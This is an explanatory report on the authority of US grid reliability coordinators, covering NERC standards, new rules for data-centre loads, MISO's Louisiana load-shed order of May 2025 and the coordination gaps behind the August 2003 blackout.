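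Coordinators can also order companies to postpone maintenance, return a line to service or change the voltage at a substation, and they can order cuts to scheduled power sales. The remedy is often redispatch, which means raising the output of some generators and lowering that of others. If power from a city's own plants costs $120 a megawatt-hour and power from a distant station costs $30, shifting 100 megawatts of generation from the distant station to the city's plants adds $9,000 an hour. IRO-001-4 does not cover payment. The plant has to comply first, and market rules or contracts later determine what it earns.

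Load shedding is the last resort because it costs far more than other measures. If customers lose $10,000 for each megawatt-hour they go without, cutting off 100 megawatts costs them $1 million an hour. The coordinator normally specifies how much load to shed, where and by when. The transmission operator divides that amount among the local companies, which choose the circuits, try to spare hospitals, and rotate the outages if they last. ERCOT, the Texas coordinator, ordered utilities to shed as much as 20,000 megawatts during the winter storm of February 2021.

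A coordinator may order a company to leave equipment as it is, for example by holding a power station at its present output or keeping a tripped line disconnected until a study is finished. These orders count as Operating Instructions because the definition covers preserving the state of the grid as well as changing it.

### Giving an order by telephone

Coordinators give most urgent orders by voice, and people mishear them. If a coordinator asks for fifty megawatts and a plant operator hears fifteen, the coordinator may not notice the missing 35 megawatts until several minutes later, when power flows haven't changed as expected.

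NERC's standard for control-room communication, COM-002, requires what operators call three-part communication. The coordinator gives an order, the recipient repeats it, though not necessarily word for word, and the coordinator confirms that the repetition is correct or gives the order again. If the recipient doesn't answer, or the coordinator can't understand the answer, the coordinator must do something else, such as calling another company. The exchange adds perhaps half a minute to an order. When a message goes to many companies at once, COM-002 requires the coordinator to verify only that at least one of them received it.

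Under COM-002, a single failure to repeat or confirm a spoken order in an emergency breaches the standard. At other times, companies need only adopt the procedure, train their staff in it and assess at least once a year whether staff follow it.

Three-part communication protects against mishearing, but not against an order that is itself wrong. If the coordinator's model is wrong and its staff name the wrong line, the recipient can repeat the instruction perfectly and then disconnect the line that was keeping the city supplied. The recipient may be the only one able to notice the mistake, because its staff know their own equipment best.

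### Where the authority comes from

Before 2005, a coordinator's authority rested on NERC's voluntary operating policies and on contracts. A utility that joined a market operator signed an agreement that gave the operator control over the use of the utility's lines, and other utilities signed narrower agreements with whichever organisation acted as their coordinator. Such a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and its wording can differ between utilities. If a utility ignores an order, the coordinator can claim damages or go to arbitration months later, which is too late to help when the problem must be fixed within half an hour. In 2003 MISO, the Midwestern coordinator, lacked clear authority over FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility on whose lines the blackout developed.

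The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force recommended in 2004 that the industry define normal, alert and emergency conditions and clarify the authority of coordinators and control areas in each. Congress added Section 215 to the Federal Power Act the next year, requiring all users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid to comply with the standards FERC approves. Congress set the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since raised it above $1.5 million.

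Section 215 doesn't mention reliability coordinators. Their authority comes from IRO-001-4, which requires certain companies to obey their orders. A coordinator can't fine a power station that ignores an order or send anyone to operate its controls. During the event, it can only order someone else to act, for example by telling the transmission operator to disconnect the station. The threat of a penalty discourages companies from refusing orders in the first place.

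Congress limited section 215 so that FERC and NERC can't use it to order anyone to build a power station or a line. A coordinator therefore has to work with the existing grid. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that FERC can't impose monetary penalties on federal agencies under the section. Federal agencies that sell power and run high-voltage lines must still comply with the standards, but they don't face the fines that a private utility could face.

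### Protecting the people who cut off customers

The Task Force found that shedding enough load in time would have kept the 2003 blackout within northern Ohio. It worried that companies and individual operators would hesitate to shed load for fear of lawsuits or retaliation. It therefore recommended that legislatures and regulators shield anyone who sheds load under approved guidelines from liability suits and publicly affirm that doing so is not a sign of operator failure.

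The fear is reasonable, because operators are more likely to be blamed for acting than for waiting. If an operator cuts off 100 megawatts and no line fails, thousands of customers know who turned off their power, and nobody can prove that it was necessary. Usually no line fails when the operator waits either, and nobody hears about the decision. So an operator who cares only about blame will tend to wait too long. Complete immunity, however, would leave a family with no remedy if their heating failed after a careless order. The Task Force's condition that the operator follow approved guidelines is a sensible compromise, though it helps less in situations the guidelines didn't anticipate, where operators are likely to hesitate most.

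Congress did not protect operators from liability in section 215, but they have partial protection from other sources. Terms of service approved by regulators commonly limit the liability of utilities and market operators to cases of gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which protects it from most private lawsuits. A utility that sheds load on a coordinator's order can also argue that the law gave it no choice. The coordinator that issued the order can't make that argument, and its staff depend on their employer to support them.

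Control-room operators sometimes also need authority over colleagues in their own company. IRO-002-4, a companion standard in NERC's 2015 filing, required each coordinator to give its operators authority to approve planned outages of its monitoring and communication systems. Without that rule, a technician could take the state estimator out of service for an upgrade during a heatwave, and the operator responsible for the grid would have no right to stop it.

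### Data centres outside the rule

IRO-001-4 lists four kinds of organisation that a coordinator can direct, and customers are not among them. When NERC drafted the standard, it removed companies that only buy and sell power and suppliers that serve customers without running any equipment, because its model of the industry did not list them as subject to a coordinator's direction. A coordinator could have a utility disconnect a customer, but it could not order the customer to do anything. This worked well enough while most customers were small and their combined demand changed predictably.

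A large data centre can draw as much power as a city, and many of them may react to the same disturbance at once. Servers can't tolerate more than a brief dip in voltage, so data centres have batteries and generators that take over when the supply is disturbed. A short circuit on a power line makes the voltage dip over a wide area, even when protective equipment disconnects the line correctly. If many data centres then switch to their own supply, the grid suddenly has too much generation, and its frequency and voltage rise.

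On 22 July 2026, nearly 3,900 megawatts of data-centre demand in Northern Virginia disappeared from the grid after a routine disturbance, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). Meier's *NERC Computational Load Update* (2026) put the figure at roughly 3,800 megawatts and noted that the fault had cleared as expected. The control centre at PJM, the regional coordinator, managed the event safely, though the effects reached across the Eastern Interconnection. Howland's *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026) reported that it was the largest such loss in PJM's history. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand had left the grid together after repeated faults on a single line.

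NERC could at first reach data centres only through the companies already on its registry, the list of organisations that must comply with its standards. In May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, the highest of three levels, setting out "Essential Actions" on large computing sites. In its plan for the alert, NERC (2026) described these as near-term steps for entities already registered. The alert applied to utilities that had such customers or might get them within two years, and NERC (2026) urged them to act before the first connection request arrived. Alerts recommend actions but do not have the force of a standard.

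On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) directed NERC to file standards for computational loads by 31 December 2026, along with the rule changes needed to register their owners and operators. NERC must also submit a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. NERC had already promised to file the first standards by the end of the year. FERC supported this but made the date mandatory because it wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable offered.

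Of the three standards NERC drafted, CLO-002-1 is the one that extends the coordinator's authority. Its text borrows from IRO-001, COM-002 and other standards (Brinckman, 2026, *NERC Computational Load Standards*). Under the August draft that Meier summarised, data centres would have to comply with Operating Instructions from transmission operators, balancing authorities and reliability coordinators. They would also have to supply operating data, maintain a working line of communication with the grid's operators, and train their staff to receive spoken instructions. If the final version keeps the grounds for refusal in IRO-001-4, data centres will not be able to refuse an instruction because of the cost of interrupting a computing job.

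According to Mali (2026), in *Reliability Compliance Update*, the rules would apply to sites that mainly house computing equipment, whether for ordinary software, artificial intelligence or cryptocurrency mining. NERC first proposed registering sites of 20 megawatts or more. After receiving comments, it raised the threshold to 50 megawatts, for sites connected at 100,000 volts or above. NERC estimated that data centres would draw 79,502 megawatts by the end of 2027, and that the new threshold would cover 68,228 of them, or 86 per cent. A 75-megawatt threshold would have covered 80 per cent. About 11,000 megawatts at smaller sites would remain beyond a coordinator's direct orders, nearly three times the amount that left the grid in July.

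Owners that have only ever been electricity customers would, once registered, have to keep the records and face the audits that utilities do, as well as answer the telephone. *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, a briefing on the April draft by the law firm Steptoe, warned of substantial exposure to FERC enforcement.

CLO-002-1 would not have prevented the July event, because the data centres' equipment reacted automatically, faster than any coordinator could have telephoned dozens of sites. To prevent a repeat, the sites have to change their settings so that their equipment stays connected through a brief dip, which is called ride-through. On 16 November, PJM asked FERC to approve ride-through requirements for sites of 50 megawatts or more. The requirements would take effect on 16 January 2027 and give existing sites a year to comply. PJM already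 serves about 10,000 megawatts of such load and forecasts up to 30,000 more by 2030. NERC's work on ride-through is at an earlier stage and will continue into 2027.

Operating Instructions would be more useful before and after a disturbance than during one. A coordinator expecting a storm could order some sites to reduce their demand, or to switch to their own generators gradually in a planned sequence. After a mass disconnection, it could order sites to stay disconnected until it was ready for them. If 3,900 megawatts of demand returned within ten minutes, power stations would have to add 390 megawatts a minute, so an uncontrolled return could cause as much trouble as the original loss.

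The standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Patel 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). They still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators at that point (Walton 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2 December 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). In August, Brinckman had estimated that FERC would approve the standards in the first quarter of 2027. Until FERC approves them and they take effect, a data centre has no duty under NERC's standards to follow a coordinator's instruction.

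### Fines and emergency orders

Two other kinds of federal authority resemble a coordinator's. NERC and FERC can penalise a company, and the US Secretary of Energy can, under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, order a company to act.

| | Reliability coordinator | NERC, Regional Entities and FERC | Secretary of Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Orders a company to change its operations | Fine a company and require it to correct its practices | Orders a company to generate, deliver or transmit power, or to make a temporary connection |
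| Usual timing | Minutes or hours before or during a problem | Months or years after a breach | Days or hours before an expected shortage, or during one |
| Source | Duties that NERC standards place on registered companies | Section 215 | Section 202(c) |

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy act in wartime or in an emergency, such as one caused by a shortage of electricity or a sudden rise in demand. An order that may conflict with environmental law lasts no more than 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it. In May 2025, days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the Secretary ordered it to keep running, and renewed the order in August. A reliability coordinator can direct a plant that is operating but can't stop its owner from retiring it.

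A power station may decline a coordinator's instruction if the extra output would break its pollution permit, but a 202(c) order can also remove that ground for refusal. During the winter storm of December 2022, the Department of Energy granted PJM's request to let power stations temporarily exceed their pollution limits. The Secretary decided that the emergency justified the pollution, while PJM's operators still decided which stations to call on and when.

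## An order to cut power in Louisiana, 25 May 2025

On the Sunday of Memorial Day weekend in 2025, MISO, the Midwestern coordinator that also covers much of Louisiana, ordered two utilities there to cut off customers immediately. It told Entergy, which serves New Orleans and much of the state, to shed 500 megawatts, and Cleco, a smaller neighbour, to shed 100. About 100,000 customers lost power on a hot afternoon, according to Axios' *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages* (2025). No line was over its limit at the time, but MISO's operators believed that losing one more line could start a cascade of failures, so they used a coordinator's most drastic power to prevent it.

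All the detailed accounts come from parties with something at stake. Entergy reviewed its own conduct, and MISO defended its own procedures. The staff of the Louisiana Public Service Commission, which regulates Entergy's Louisiana company and Cleco but has no power over MISO, also reviewed the event. The three parties largely agree on the sequence of events but disagree about who was at fault.

### Why New Orleans was short of power

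New Orleans lies in a load pocket, an area that depends on imported power and has few lines to bring it in. The Gulf, the river and the lake leave little room to build more. In March 2025 a tornado damaged Nelson–Richard, a 500,000-volt line that is one of four major lines into the pocket. The line was still out of service when the order came on 25 May, and it returned two days later.

The commission's staff calculated that more than half of the generation in the pocket was also unavailable. MISO's *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025), a set of slides for the commission, listed four generating units on planned outages, totalling 2,654 megawatts. Another eight, totalling 3,867 megawatts, had broken down, six of them since 21 May. Other units were running below capacity, which removed a further 1,100 megawatts.

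MISO had approved the planned outages, and it can make an owner reschedule one that threatens reliability. According to Entergy's *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025), MISO did not ask the company to move any, and two of the units that were out could have prevented the cuts or made them smaller. Entergy also blamed a rule in MISO's market. If a plant has sold its capacity for a season and is then out for more than 31 days of that season, its owner must buy replacement capacity or pay a penalty. Owners therefore spread long outages across two seasons, which moves some of the work out of the mild months. Entergy has an interest in blaming the rule, but the incentive it describes is real, and the rule may have made MISO's job as reliability coordinator harder that afternoon.

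The commission's staff found no imprudent maintenance at the plants the commission regulates. They had less information about the other plants, and some of those plants' owners declined to disclose anything.

Heat is a disputed cause. On the day, MISO blamed high temperatures for "higher-than-expected demand", in a post quoted by the American Public Power Association. Entergy reported that temperatures were close to the forecast and that forecasting errors played no part. In its slides for the commission, MISO still cited several days of building heat but did not call the demand unexpected.

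### A limit declared on the spot

An IROL is a limit that guards against cascading outages, and coordinators normally set it in advance. Entergy's system had none because it does not need any in its normal configuration. But MISO can also declare a "temporary IROL" during an event, and NERC's 2024 review found no other coordinator that does this.

MISO's *Transmission System Emergency* (2023) sets out the procedure. It begins when contingency analysis shows that a single failure would load some line above 125 per cent of its emergency rating, or would push voltage below its emergency limit. An engineer then has 15 minutes to study whether a cascade would follow:

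1. Take the latest state estimate and remove the line or generator that might fail.
2. Remove the most overloaded line that remains, and recalculate the flows.
3. Repeat until no line is above 125 per cent and voltages are within their emergency range.
4. Add up the customer demand lost along the way.

If the total is 1,000 megawatts or more, MISO declares a temporary IROL, with the usual deadline (Tv) of 30 minutes. If the total is lower, MISO ends the emergency. If the engineer cannot finish in 15 minutes, or the calculation cannot be solved, MISO treats the condition as a temporary IROL.

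On 25 May MISO feared that the loss of the 500,000-volt Franklin–McKnight line would overload a smaller line between Barker Corner and Bogalusa. MISO told the commission that a study had identified an IROL at 4:00 pm. Lane Sisung, a consultant to the commission, also said that the study had predicted cascading outages, according to the transcript of the October hearing, the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *LPSC B&E Open Session* (2025). Entergy, however, reported that MISO's calculation never reached a solution, so MISO declared the limit by default.

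If Entergy is right, MISO cut off about 100,000 customers without having established that a cascade would otherwise follow. The default rule is still defensible, because an unsolved case can mean voltage collapse, and more study would have used up the time left to act.

A temporary IROL leaves the utility without a prepared plan. When a coordinator sets a limit months ahead, the transmission operator can add it to its own monitoring, choose which circuits to disconnect and practise doing so. Entergy learned that it had to cut 500 megawatts only when MISO telephoned that afternoon. But the two had been discussing the constraint since 22 May, early enough to draw up a list of circuits. They seem not to have done so because both thought they had a solution that would keep everyone connected.

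### The afternoon of 25 May

The solution was a reconfiguration, which means switching lines so that power takes a different route. Entergy proposed it on 22 May and MISO agreed. The table follows Entergy's timeline, with the time of Cleco's order from MISO.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:56 pm | MISO tells Entergy that the reconfiguration would remove the problem |
| 3:59 pm | MISO declares an emergency but requests no action |
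| 4:04 pm | MISO asks Entergy to study the reconfiguration again |
| 4:20 pm | MISO orders Entergy to shed 500 megawatts |
| 4:25 pm | Entergy asks about the reconfiguration, and MISO says that it will not work |
| 4:30 pm | MISO orders Cleco to shed 100 megawatts |
| 4:33 pm | Entergy begins to cut off customers |
| 4:39 pm | Entergy has shed 75 megawatts |
| 4:53 pm | The projected overload falls below 125 per cent |
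| 5:50 pm | MISO begins to allow Entergy to reconnect customers |
| 10:41 pm | Entergy reconnects the last of them |

Cleco (2025) said that its own order came half an hour later, at 5 pm, and that roughly 25,000 of its customers lost power for under two hours. Entergy cut 458 megawatts in all, slightly less than MISO had ordered.

Entergy counts 33 minutes from the order to the end of the danger, three more than the usual limit of 30. Under the 2023 procedure, the 30 minutes begin when MISO identifies the condition or when the 15 minutes for the study run out. If MISO identified the limit at 4:00, according to its slides, the grid exceeded it for 53 minutes. If the study began with the emergency at 3:59 and took the full 15 minutes, the count is 39 minutes. Sisung described a stricter rule, in which the study takes up half of the 30 minutes, and NERC's reviewers had understood the practice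 the same way.

Of the 53 minutes, MISO took 20 to give the order, Entergy took 13 to start cutting power, and the cuts took another 20 to have enough effect. If Entergy had started immediately, the total would still have been 40 minutes. Entergy would then have met a 30-minute deadline counted from the order, but MISO would have missed one counted from 4:00.

Entergy concluded that it had broken no standard. It argues that the rule against exceeding an "identified" IROL for longer than Tv did not apply to it, because MISO did not tell it that day that there was a temporary IROL or when the Tv period had started. On that reading, the deadline applied only to MISO, which cannot operate Entergy's breakers. The argument serves Entergy's interests, but it has some merit, since a company can hardly meet a deadline that nobody has told it about. In 2024, NERC's reviewers had already asked for clearer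 guidance on such conditions. Entergy has said that until it gets that guidance, it will try to resolve any temporary IROL within 30 minutes of when the condition arose, if it knows when that was.

### Two models of the same grid

When the order came, Entergy's software still showed that the reconfiguration would work, but MISO's showed that it would not. Entergy later understood the reason to be low voltage.

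Entergy modelled its own lines in detail but represented neighbouring utilities, including Cleco, in simplified form. MISO's model included the full network of every utility in its region. A reconfiguration moves power from one route to another. If the new route runs through a neighbour's network, a simplified model can show the relief on the first route without showing the problems on the second. Sisung told the commission that the plan caused problems elsewhere when MISO tested it again. Entergy has since decided to add more of Cleco's equipment to its model.

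The difference between the models explains only part of the surprise, because MISO had itself endorsed the plan. At 12:56 pm, according to Entergy, MISO told it that with the reconfiguration "we don't even have to shed load". By Sisung's account, the projected overload rose from about 110 per cent in the late morning to 125 per cent in the afternoon. MISO gave the commission's staff another explanation, that the plan concerned load shedding after a line had failed, not before. Dana Shelton, the staff's lawyer, said that the two companies told slightly different stories and had misunderstood each other on this point. Entergy's quotation from the midday call supports its version, but MISO was describing conditions at midday and could not guarantee that the plan would still work at four o'clock.

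Under MISO's procedure, operators who can't agree on real-time conditions use the most conservative values. Entergy therefore could not have won the argument at 4:25, and it probably should not have. The order cut power to about 100,000 customers for some hours, perhaps without need, but if MISO was right, leaving the power on could have caused a cascade affecting a much larger area.

MISO is easier to fault for what it told Entergy before the order. When MISO called at 3:59, it did not say that the reconfiguration might fail, and five minutes later it asked Entergy to study the plan again in case it was used. Entergy was still preparing to switch lines when it should have been choosing which customers to disconnect.

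### "The Slidell and New Orleans areas"

The order required Entergy to shed 500 megawatts "in the Slidell and New Orleans areas". Entergy's transmission control room relayed it word for word to the distribution control room, which runs the local circuits. Staff there replied that Cleco controlled the load in Slidell and that their load-shedding software did not have 500 megawatts available. They began disconnecting circuits by hand.

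The distribution operators had cut 75 megawatts after six minutes. At that rate, cutting 500 megawatts would have taken 40 minutes. The transmission operators then took over and opened high-voltage breakers, which disconnect far more customers at a time. Entergy normally sheds load through the distribution room because its staff rank circuits by their importance to public safety and cut the critical ones last. The first 75 megawatts of cuts did not affect priority customers, but the faster method gave Entergy much less chance to protect them.

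The location of the cuts matters as much as their size. Engineers use a shift factor, the change in flow on a line for each megawatt of demand removed at a given place:

load to cut = relief needed ÷ shift factor

Suppose a line has an emergency rating of 400 megawatts and would carry 520, or 130 per cent of that rating, after a failure. To bring the load below 125 per cent, or 500 megawatts, operators need 20 megawatts of relief. They must cut 500 megawatts of demand where the shift factor, the relief from each megawatt cut, is 0.04, but only 250 where it is 0.08. In some places, cutting demand makes the overload worse. MISO could calculate these factors for the whole region, while Entergy's operators had to rely on experience to choose locations in New Orleans.

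Entergy said MISO's earlier orders had named specific equipment, and this one was too vague for it to use its normal procedures. MISO's procedure provides for a targeted calculation only if time permits. Otherwise the operator uses judgement to decide where to cut power and how much, so a general order was within MISO's rules. At the October hearing, Todd Hillman, MISO's chief customer officer, accepted that MISO has a responsibility to be as clear and specific as possible.

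Entergy also reported being unsure whether it could question a vague order or advise its distribution staff on how to carry one out. Asking for details is not a refusal under IRO-001-4, and the standard's drafting team had said that a recipient may question an instruction after repeating it back. Entergy agrees with that reading but wants SERC, the Regional Entity for the area, to confirm it. Despite its uncertainty, Entergy called MISO about the reconfiguration. Shelton said that Entergy also had to ask which load MISO meant.

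Asking a question about an order takes a minute or two, while correcting a power cut made in the wrong place could take much longer. A utility could use questions to delay an order it dislikes, but it can avoid most of that risk by starting on whatever it can safely cut while it waits for an answer.

Some of the difficulty was Entergy's own, because its procedures were written on the assumption that the distribution room would always carry out load shedding, and it had no internal communication plan for this kind of emergency. In *A message to customers in South Louisiana*, written soon after the event, Entergy admitted that the outage had not gone satisfactorily.

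### No public warning

The public heard nothing until the power went off, although the utilities had known for at least 48 hours that the grid was under strain, according to Axios. Eric Skrmetta, the commission's vice chairman, called this poor workmanship. He pointed out that nobody had asked customers to use less power or called on the businesses that accept lower rates in return for occasional interruptions.

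MISO first answered that a transmission emergency differs from a shortage of generation. Operators can usually see a shortage coming, and a series of public alerts accompanies it. MISO told the commission that a transmission emergency happens very quickly, requires action within 30 minutes and involves no public declaration. MISO's procedure also restricts what it may tell the public about reliability, to protect the grid. The Center Square's *MISO addresses New Orleans outage, defends decision* reported that MISO defended the cuts as a last resort to prevent a wider collapse.

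The explanation holds for many transmission emergencies but is weak for this one, because the projected overload had been climbing for hours. MISO later conceded to its board that it should have done more to warn of the danger beforehand, according to RTO Insider's *MISO Says Public Communication Needs Work After NOLA Load Shed*. Jennifer Curran, MISO's senior vice president for planning and operations, told the commission that MISO does not always see such trouble coming but had seen it this time.

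The utilities had their own reasons for not warning the public. Entergy believed until 4:25 that the reconfiguration would keep everyone connected. It also relied on MISO to trigger its public messages, and outside officials were contacting it with concerns before its communications staff knew about the cuts. Cleco said it had no time to warn anyone. According to MISO's slides, it had been talking with operators in the region since 23 May, but the commission's staff found that these conversations had not included Cleco, which first heard of possible load shedding when it received the order.

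Customers had no claim against MISO. Commissioner Foster Campbell asked about refunds for businesses that had lost an evening's trade, citing an outage in Shreveport that a different coordinator, the Southwest Power Pool, had ordered on 26 April. Matt Loftus, a lawyer for MISO, replied that MISO's tariff does not authorise compensation for interruptions, and that the commission approves similar limits for the utilities it regulates.

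### What the reviews recommended

The commission's staff wanted MISO to replace its single trigger with two. At a projected overload of 125 per cent, MISO would alert the utilities and the public. It would order load shedding only at a higher level, and the staff suggested 150 per cent. Entergy had also questioned MISO's threshold, noting that a NERC standard forbids protective relays from tripping a line loaded below 150 per cent.

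Curran defended 125 per cent as a balance between cutting off customers too readily and risking a cascade, and said that a line at about 150 per cent is very close to the edge. MISO chose the figure before most of the Louisiana utilities joined, and neither FERC nor NERC has to approve it. Sisung acknowledged that NERC does not define an IROL by any percentage. The 125 per cent figure is within the range of assumptions that NERC's reviewers found among coordinators.

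The first stage of the staff's proposal has little downside. The case for the second depends on whether a line can safely run at between 125 and 150 per cent. Even if its relay doesn't trip, the line can still sag into a tree. Waiting could also make the eventual cuts much larger. In the example above, suppose the coordinator waits until the projected flow is 610 megawatts, just over 150 per cent. If the line turns out to be unsafe above 500 megawatts, operators must reduce its flow by 110 megawatts, which means cutting 2,750 megawatts of demand instead of 500. But if the line can survive at 150 per cent for long enough to let operators act, cutting off customers at 125 is needless. Sisung offered the 150 per cent figure as a basis for discussion with MISO, which seems appropriate.

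The staff also asked MISO to start expensive power stations in load pockets more readily, and recommended clearer rules on when utilities must notify the public and the commission. They noted that the commission cannot hold a market operator accountable for load shedding that the operator orders. They proposed to count this as a drawback when they assess whether Louisiana's utilities should belong to one.

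Entergy mostly recommended changes to the order itself. It wanted MISO to state that it has declared a temporary IROL, give a time for carrying out the instruction, and either list suitable substations with their shift factors or define the area electrically. Entergy also committed to having MISO test any reconfiguration when it is proposed, calling on interruptible customers when it forecasts tight conditions, and inviting MISO to its load-shedding drills.

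MISO promised the commission that it would review the temporary IROL and, after consulting its members, adopt a process very similar to the staff's two steps. In the months after the event, it issued so many advisories that another commissioner, Jean-Paul Coussan, complained. Advisories every few days do not help a utility decide when to prepare, and Hillman admitted that MISO had probably been overcompensating.

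The Louisiana Public Service Commission voted unanimously on 23 October 2025 to accept its staff's report, according to its *Minutes from October 23, 2025 Open Session* (2025). The vote could not change MISO's procedures. MISO planned a new transmission warning for 2026 to give its members advance notice when scarce transmission capacity raises the risk of load shedding, according to RTO Insider's *MISO to Debut Tx Warning System in 2026*. It also planned a study of load pockets, expected to begin the same year according to the *May 25 Outage After Action Report* (2025), in which the consumer group Alliance for Affordable Energy summarized the reviews. Entergy had identified the need for upgrades to address the underlying shortage of lines in 2006, according to The Lens' *Why MISO's 2026 grid analysis matters to Louisianans*.

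None of the reviews disputed MISO's authority to give the order. Entergy obeyed although its own software showed that the cuts were unnecessary, and said afterwards that it would do the same again in the same circumstances. Cleco obeyed an order it had made no preparations for. The duty to comply was enough to get the power cut off, but it did not fix the problems with the order, which came late, did not identify the right customers and contradicted what MISO had told Entergy three and a half hours earlier.

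## Seams between coordinators and the blackout of August 2003

MISO was the coordinator for both Entergy and Cleco, so in Louisiana one control room could test a plan against both companies' networks and order both of them to act. No single control room can do that when a problem crosses from one coordinator's area into another's. Grid operators call the boundary between two coordinators' areas a seam, and they use the same word for the boundary between two utilities under one coordinator. Power flows across a seam as it does anywhere else on the grid, but operators on one side receive information and orders from the other only if people have arranged for it.

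Four kinds of gap can exist at a seam between coordinators, and all four existed in northern Ohio on 14 August 2003. Suppose three lines supply a city, two of them in coordinator A's area and one in coordinator B's. There is a gap in data if B's line trips and A does not find out. There is a gap in models if both know that the line is in service, but A's software limits it to 700 megawatts and B's to 500. There is a gap in procedure if both see that losing another line would overload B's line, but they have never agreed who should choose the remedy. There is a gap in authority if A knows that a power station in B's area must reduce its output but has no right to order this.

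### Who watched northern Ohio

FirstEnergy, the utility that serves Cleveland and Akron, ran its Ohio lines as one control area, with MISO as its coordinator. The coordinator for American Electric Power (AEP), FirstEnergy's neighbour to the south, was PJM. A line between the Star and South Canton substations joined the two utilities, and each owned the part in its own territory, so one end was in MISO's area and the other in PJM's. FirstEnergy itself was also split between the two coordinators. Four of its seven utility companies made up the Ohio control area under MISO, and the other three, in the mid-Atlantic region, were under PJM.

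MISO coordinated 37 control areas, spread from Manitoba to Kentucky and from Montana to western Pennsylvania, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. PJM coordinated nine. Their common boundary had 18 interfaces, each between a control area on MISO's side and one on PJM's. In New York, by contrast, one organisation was both the coordinator and the only control area. MISO also had less authority over its members than PJM had over its own.

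Before FERC approved MISO, it asked NERC whether MISO and PJM could keep the grid reliable under their proposed arrangements, and NERC provisionally said yes. NERC audited both coordinators' plans in late 2002, and they were still addressing some of the auditors' recommendations when the Task Force reported in 2004.

The main events of the afternoon, in Eastern Daylight Time, were these:

| Time | Event |
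|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator stops giving usable results |
| 13:31 | Eastlake 5, a large generating unit near Cleveland, shuts down |
| 14:02 | The Stuart–Atlanta line, in PJM's area, trips |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's control room loses its alarms |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line trips, and the grid no longer satisfies N-1 |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line trips |
| 15:35 | AEP asks PJM to relieve the Star–South Canton line |
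| 15:41 | Star–South Canton trips for the last time |
| 15:56 | PJM tells FirstEnergy that the Sammis–Star line is overloaded |
| 16:04 | MISO's software is fully working again |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star trips, and the cascade begins |

### MISO loses its view

MISO's state estimator, the software that turns meter readings into a consistent picture of the grid, first failed because MISO's model did not show that a line in Indiana had tripped at about 12:12. Nobody had yet set up the automatic link that would have updated the line's status. An analyst corrected it by hand and had good results by 13:07. He had switched off the trigger that ran the software every five minutes so that he could work on the problem, and he forgot to switch it back on before he went to lunch.

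MISO discovered this at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the software failed again. The Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio had touched a tree and gone out of service more than half an hour earlier, but MISO's model still showed it in service. The line was in Dayton Power and Light's control area, which PJM coordinated. At 15:09 a MISO engineer suggested that the line was causing the problem, and an operator told him, wrongly, that it was in service. The engineer kept trying to make the calculation work with the line in the model until about 15:29, when MISO telephoned PJM, which confirmed that the line was out. The estimator solved once MISO had corrected the model, and at 15:41 an engineer ran a successful contingency analysis.

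The investigators' simulations found that losing the Stuart–Atlanta line did not change the flows or voltages on FirstEnergy's system. The loss mattered only because the line's wrong status disabled the software MISO should have been using to monitor FirstEnergy.

MISO had tried to check the line's status in a shared NERC outage database and found no entry for Stuart–Atlanta. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) explains that owners had 24 hours to report an outage there, so a missing entry did not mean the line was in service. Dayton Power and Light had broken no deadline, but MISO was treating the database as if it were updated in real time.

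MISO's second tool, which monitored selected groups of lines called flowgates, got its outage data from the same database, so after 15:05 it still modeled Harding–Chamberlin as in service. NERC found that, with current data, the tool would have shown by 15:10 that losing Hanna–Juniper would overload another line.

MISO received the signals from Harding–Chamberlin's circuit breakers as they opened, but its system displayed them as changes to individual breakers, and an operator had to look up which line each breaker served. MISO did not learn that the line had tripped until its staff read the log that evening. A coordinator can therefore receive data from across a seam and still have a data gap if it has not connected the data to its picture of the grid.

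### FirstEnergy loses its alarms

FirstEnergy's operators had been short of reactive power, which holds up voltage, since early afternoon. At 13:16 they asked the operator of the Eastlake 5 generating unit for more. The unit's voltage control failed as he pushed it to its limit, and it shut down at 13:31 while producing 612 megawatts. FirstEnergy then had to bring in more power over its lines from the south. It did not report the loss to MISO, which left voltage monitoring to its members.

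At 14:14 the program that raised alarms in FirstEnergy's control room stalled. The rest of the system went on collecting accurate readings and sending them to MISO and AEP, but the operators relied on alarms to notice changes, and they took the silence to mean that nothing had changed. Automatic pages alerted the company's computer staff that two servers had failed, and at 15:08 the staff finished restarting one of them. The alarms were still not working, but the staff did not ask the operators about them.

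For about an hour and a half, neighbours had information about FirstEnergy's grid that FirstEnergy lacked. At 14:27 the Star–South Canton line touched a tree, tripped and reconnected automatically. AEP saw this at its end of the line and called FirstEnergy at 14:32, but FirstEnergy had no record of a trip. AEP called again at 15:19, after a technician had confirmed the event at the substation, and FirstEnergy's operator replied that without an alarm he saw no problem. AEP then decided to treat the evidence as a fluke.

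The two companies made a mistake at the seam even though they had shared the data. Their accounts of a line they both owned contradicted each other, and they accepted the one that showed nothing wrong. Under NERC's policies, they should have operated according to the more cautious account, but the Task Force found that the policies did not specify how.

### From 15:05 to 15:41

At 15:05:41 the Harding–Chamberlin line touched a tree and tripped while carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load. Every remaining line was within its normal rating, but the system could no longer withstand another failure. Losing the Hanna–Juniper line would have pushed the Star–Juniper line past its emergency limit, and losing the Perry nuclear plant would have overloaded two other lines. None of these overloads appeared in simulations with Eastlake 5 still running.

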